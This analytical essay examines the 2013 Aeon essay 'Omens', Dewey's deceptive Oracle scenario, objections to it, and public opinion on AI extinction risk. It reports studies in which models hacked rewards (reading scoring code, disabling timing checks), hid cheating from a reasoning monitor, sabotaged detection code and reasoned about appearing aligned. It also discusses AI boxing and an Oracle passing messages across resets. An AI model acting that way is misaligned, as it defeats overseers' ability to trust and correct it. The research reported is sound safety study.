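Even a machine that did want reward might not become as capable as Dewey's Oracle. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that the reinforcement learners of its day might never become superintelligent, because they had no model of themselves and so couldn't protect or improve their own hardware. The Oracle must have such a model, because it defends its button.

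### Reward hacking in trained models

Experiments can now test some of this. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. The model did this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger and more varied set of tasks, mostly in software. METR thought the difference arose mainly because o3 could see the full scoring code in RE-Bench. In one task, where it had to write a faster program, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring code had already worked out, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this fitted the user's intentions, and each time it answered no.

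Punishing such behaviour can teach a model to hide it. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned, while training on programming problems, to make its programs quit before the tests could run. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

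Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, comes closest to the Oracle's deception. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. Asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better, cutting the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, though the model cheated as much as before.

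These results partly support Dewey's first premise. Training for a score can produce a system that pursues the score and can tell that its users would object. But Turner can reply that training only strengthened a habit of cheating and created no desire for reward, and that account fits o3's behaviour about equally well. The break-in by AI agents that METR investigated in August 2026 is harder to explain as habit, because the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

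The evidence that a machine would behave well while weak is more limited. Anthropic's model presented itself differently in different settings, but only after the researchers had taught it how to cheat, and it wrote its deceptive reasoning where they could read it. None of these experiments involved plans lasting years or showed that a single answer could give a machine a decisive advantage.

### Could people just use it as a tool?

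In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an objection that applies to the Oracle. He distinguished agents from tools. An agent calculates which action would best achieve its goal and then takes it, while a tool shows people the result of the calculation, along with other options and the reasons for them. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route but has no goal of getting anyone to drive it. Karnofsky thought even a very powerful AI could work this way, with no goal of its own and therefore no reason to deceive.

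Dewey's Oracle chooses its answers for the button presses they will bring, so for Karnofsky's purposes it is an agent, even though it looks like a tool because it only produces answers. Karnofsky's proposal would avoid the outcome in Dewey's story if engineers could build a machine that chose answers only for being correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, replied that Google Maps is safe partly because routes are simple. People know what they want from a route and can easily check whether they got it. A plan for curing a disease might have a million consequences, and the machine could not summarise it fairly without knowing which ones people care about. The writer Gwern Branwen added in 2016 that tools would lose out commercially to agents, which don't have to wait for a human to approve every step. That prediction has held up well, as companies now sell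 AI agents that write and run software with little supervision.

Some answers are easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it. A new medicine is harder to check because testing normally begins with making some, and in Dewey's story it is too late by then. Still, his engineers are very careless. They could have asked for a cure whose workings they understood, or had other experts and machines examine the sequence before anyone made it.

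### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this whole kind of story. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) begins with a newer example, the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with several forecasters. Its plot is close to Dewey's. A superintelligent AI waits until its makers think they have made it safe, provides cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills everyone. Two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker had called most such scenarios "preposterous".

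Pinker's main objection is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) summarizes the November version of this objection as the claim that intelligence is a mechanism and not an "elixir". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that each generation of language models has been better than the last at a wide range of skills, often without special training in each, and that this improvement need not stop at the human level.

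Alexander's argument about whether machines will surpass people is stronger than Pinker's, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters for Dewey's story. The Oracle has to design a microscopic factory that works the first time, without a laboratory. Dewey partly accounts for this, because people spend years feeding the machine information and could unknowingly run its experiments. Whether that would be enough depends on biology and engineering, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

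ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces another, earlier argument by Pinker, that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid" and no advanced society would give it power. He adds that people wrongly expect intelligence to bring a will to power because the two happen to occur together in humans. He was still arguing about this in November, when Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, interviewed him on a podcast. The opening question was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

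However, the Oracle understands human goals and uses them to win trust, and it seeks power only as a means to more presses. Pinker has a stronger point when he doubts that people would empower such a machine. Dewey answers that they would do so gradually, after years of excellent results, without knowing its goal. Pinker also dismisses numerical estimates of AI doom as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins quotes, but this criticism doesn't apply to Dewey, who gave Andersen no estimate.

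### The sealed vault

Andersen proposes keeping the Oracle in an AI box, a set of barriers meant to stop it from affecting the world except through a narrow channel. He imagines a vault deep in an Alaskan mountain, with explosives around it and a metal cage to block radio signals. The machine can answer only "yes" or "no", so it can't charm or bribe a guard. Its keepers might also reset it after every question to prevent it from making long-term plans.

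Dewey objected that the builders would have made a powerful system "that is your enemy" and put it "in a cage". He doubted that resets would help for long. The Oracle needs information about the world to answer questions, and it might notice that people have technology they could not have invented without help. It could then guess that it had run before and start leaving messages for its future selves. This assumes that it cares about button presses after the next reset, which a short-sighted machine would not.

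The yes-or-no rule would prevent the scenario Dewey describes, because the Oracle could not provide a genetic sequence. But it would also prevent the Oracle from providing a real cure in that form. The keepers would be under constant pressure to allow slightly fuller answers, especially after years of correct ones. In 2011, Dewey had tried to make confinement unnecessary by changing the machine's goals.

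## Did the essay change public awareness of AI risk?

*Omens* probably changed public awareness of AI risk only a little, although no known survey isolates its effect, and neither Aeon nor FHI seems to have published a readership figure. The available evidence is links and comments from February and March 2013, which show who shared the essay and what they thought of it. Most of the growth in public concern came later and has better-documented causes.

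### Who passed it on

The Future of Humanity Institute said on its website that the essay had been "very popular" and mentioned links from the Long Now Foundation and kottke.org. The institute gave no numbers and had an obvious interest in the publicity.

Jason Kottke's post on kottke.org, *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, focused on the AI passage. He called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months" and quoted Dewey's story almost in full. On a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, a poster who already knew the subject thought the essay was perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience.

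Other admirers said little about AI. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quoted Andersen on human technology and on the trillions of people who might never be born, but did not mention AI. Afflictor's *As The Dinosaurs Discovered, Our Solar System Has Its Own Dangers* picked out the passage on exploding stars. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), on Paul Gilster's blog about interstellar flight, praised "a superb feature" but skipped the AI section and discussed the Fermi paradox. Gilster concluded that humanity needs a strong space programme, because colonies elsewhere could survive a disaster on Earth, including "runaway artificial intelligence". Dewey's story suggests otherwise, since his Oracle plans to deal with asteroids and the expansion of the Sun, and a colony on Mars would probably be within its reach.

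The essay also benefited from lucky timing. Ten days before Aeon published it, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and an asteroid passed close to the Earth on the same day. Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* began with both events before turning to Andersen. Some of the interest in his essay probably came from interest in meteors and asteroids.

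### What changed in the retelling

Quartz quoted Dewey's description of the machine that turns the Earth into button-pressing equipment, but introduced it with "Bostrom explains" and never mentioned Dewey. Readers therefore took a new research fellow's vivid example for the considered view of the institute's director. Quartz also ranked nuclear weapons, engineered microbes, AI and the great filter "in increasing order of existential dread", although Andersen had discussed the first three roughly in the order they arose.

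A second short summary, Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, went further, saying that the people Andersen had met feared AI far more than asteroids, nuclear war or global warming. This has some basis, since Andersen wrote that nuclear weapons would not be the most dangerous technology and that natural hazards did not worry Bostrom much. But neither Gizmodo nor Quartz mentioned that Dewey was unsure whether AI was the biggest risk.

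Global warming is a stranger addition, because Andersen never discusses it. Quartz also listed it among the dangers that Bostrom considers "mere trifles", but the quotation it used as evidence was about how long civilisation might take to recover after using up its fossil fuels. Bostrom did hold a similar view, telling Labaree (2014) in an interview for *Our science-fiction apocalypse* that global warming was "very unlikely to produce an existential catastrophe". The two summaries were therefore fairly close to his opinion, but wrong to attribute it to Andersen's essay.

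Within weeks, accounts of the essay consistently dropped the doubts and focused on Bostrom, the famous name. Even FHI's list of writings on existential risk describes the essay as an "Interview with Nick Bostrom", though Dewey supplied most of its material on AI.

### The readers who weren't convinced

Andersen quoted no outside critic of the AI scenario, although Karnofsky had published his argument for tool-like AI seven months before the Oxford visit. Some readers raised their own objections on the discussion site MetaFilter on 27 February 2013. Their thread, *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), had almost the same headline as Gizmodo's summary, so many of them saw the essay presented as a claim about AI before they read it.

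One commenter, Kevin Street, had read only as far as the nanofactory. He called the scenario "Total science fiction, in other words", but also very interesting. Another commenter called the AI section a tired cliché of the genre.

A more substantial complaint came from a commenter called Authorized User, who wrote that the Oracle story leaves out all the intermediate steps. People would first build systems that model the world without making plans, and then general intelligences less capable than humans. By the time people understood thinking well enough to build an Oracle, they would have changed almost beyond recognition. The commenter was right that weaker general systems would come first, and researchers have used them to study reward hacking before the stakes became existential. But the commenter was wrong to expect that understanding would come first too. Engineers trained these systems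 without knowing how thinking works, so the intermediate steps are less reassuring than the commenter supposed.

The commenter flabdablet argued that the human brain is so efficient that a comparable machine might need several orders of magnitude more power, and that nobody should call an intelligence unrestricted if it still has to get rid of its heat. At 51, he expected human-comparable AI to remain science fiction for the rest of his life. He was right about the power, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and AI data centres use many megawatts, but companies were willing to pay for it. His point still counts against stories in which a machine becomes vastly more capable overnight on the hardware it already has.

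In the same thread, a reader called From Bklyn wrote that the essay had revealed "all kinds of new things I didn't even know to be afraid of". This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind, but it is only one comment and may be a joke.

### Later life

*Omens* has received modest attention since it was published. Introductions to Bostrom's work recommend it, and a blog about AI reposted it in full in April 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject popular. The first part of The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom is also headed "Omens", but the word is an obvious choice for a piece about extinction, and there is no evidence that the magazine took it from Andersen.

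The essay's clearest effect may have been on Andersen's career, though that is also hard to establish. He was deputy editor of Aeon before he joined The Atlantic in 2015, according to a speaker's biography for a ScienceWriters meeting, and he went on to oversee the magazine's science and technology coverage. He wrote about AI several more times, including a 2020 article on Chinese surveillance and a 2023 article on the danger of giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

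Andersen's longest later article on the subject was The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), published online as *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*. It opens with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Andersen about a dangerous AI that the company had built but would never release. Altman added that his employees often lost sleep over what they might one day release without fully understanding it. Andersen had heard a research fellow imagine such a machine over tea in December 2012, and a little over ten years later he was hearing about the danger from the head of a company building the technology.

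### What else raised the alarm

Andersen wrote about people who were already becoming well known. He mentions that Bostrom had given a keynote on extinction risks at a US State Department conference in 2012 and had joined Stephen Hawking as an adviser to the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had set up the centre in Cambridge in 2012, and newspapers around the world had covered it. Bostrom's academic paper on existential risk, published in early 2013, prompted separate coverage such as Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*.

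The events of 2014 reached far more people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared building AI to summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015, thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial. In February, Altman, who had not yet co-founded OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and also recommended Bostrom's book.

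Musk and Altman both cited the book without mentioning the essay. The essay cannot have inspired the book, because Bostrom was already writing it when Andersen visited him. Some readers may have discovered the book through the essay, but there is no evidence of this.

Press coverage of AI had started to grow earlier still. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009, four years before *Omens*. Coverage had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, though worries about losing control of AI had become more common in the years before the study. One newspaper is a narrow sample, but the findings suggest that Andersen joined an existing trend.

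OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who heard warnings about AI no longer had to imagine the technology, because they could try an early version of it themselves. In May 2023, Hinton, Altman and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The largest recent burst of attention began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that Coxon's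 posts received 169 million views within five days. A personal blog is not the best source for this figure, and a view may be only a glance, but it is very unlikely that "Omens", a long essay in a young online magazine, reached nearly as many people.

### How much opinion has moved

No pollster seems to have asked Americans about AI and extinction in 2013, so there is no baseline from before the essay. Monmouth University asked in 2015, after Musk's and Hawking's warnings, and again in January 2023. YouGov asked 20,810 adults a differently worded question in April 2023 and has repeated it since, including in November 2023, late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs) and 2025. Two newer polls, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each use their own wording.

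| When | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth | Worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | The same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | YouGov | The same | 36% |
| Mid-2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
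| May–June 2026 | Jain | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

We can't compare the last row directly with the earlier ones, because it is easier to agree that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a figure between the two extremes for the same month. Concern has clearly risen since 2024, but it fell before that. This pattern looks more like people reacting to the news than an argument slowly spreading.

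The rise also differs by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. By then the left-wing press had taken up the cause. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Nothing in *Omens* would appeal especially to liberals, so the gap is another reason to look for more recent causes.

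Most people do not share the specific fear described in the essay, that a machine could be dangerous without any human enemy behind it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% of respondents named nuclear war, which Andersen thought humanity would probably survive.

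The concern is also often shallow. In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, a quarter thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not list it among their two most important issues. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did list it. The poll came before the September warnings, and that share may have grown since. But even in September, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

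### Did the AI industry invent the story?

A month after Coxon resigned, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The industry, he writes, has exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a public culture poorly equipped to question technologists. He says the industry presents its founders as geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and journalists then assume that the technology's makers must know best. Ball objects to this framing rather than to anyone's estimate of the probability. James O'Sullivan's "The Politics of Superintelligence", published in Noema in December 2025, likewise treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as political as much as technical.

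*Omens* counts against the claim that AI companies started the story of AI risk. The people it quotes all had ties to a university institute, whose first funder, James Martin, had made his money in IT long before companies sold chatbots. Dewey had left Google to study the problem. Ball himself cites Bostrom's book and Hawking's warnings as earlier versions of the story, and neither man worked for an AI company. Bostrom clearly influenced Altman before Altman became an AI executive.

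The weaker charge that technology money helped spread the story is much more plausible, though the story did not begin with AI companies. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre, and in 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, part of which went to FHI. In 2013 a MetaFilter commenter was already repeating a joke that Yudkowsky belonged to the billionaire Peter Thiel's posse. Andersen's own reporting shows that by 2023 AI company executives were among the most prominent people telling the story.

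Ball is also right that working on a technology doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. That warning would have helped Andersen in 2013, when he let one small group describe both the danger and its importance. But a story's history is weak evidence about whether it is true. To support his headline's claim that AI won't kill everyone, Ball would have to address the arguments about reward and deception, whoever first made them.

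The polls are also evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they defer to its makers. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
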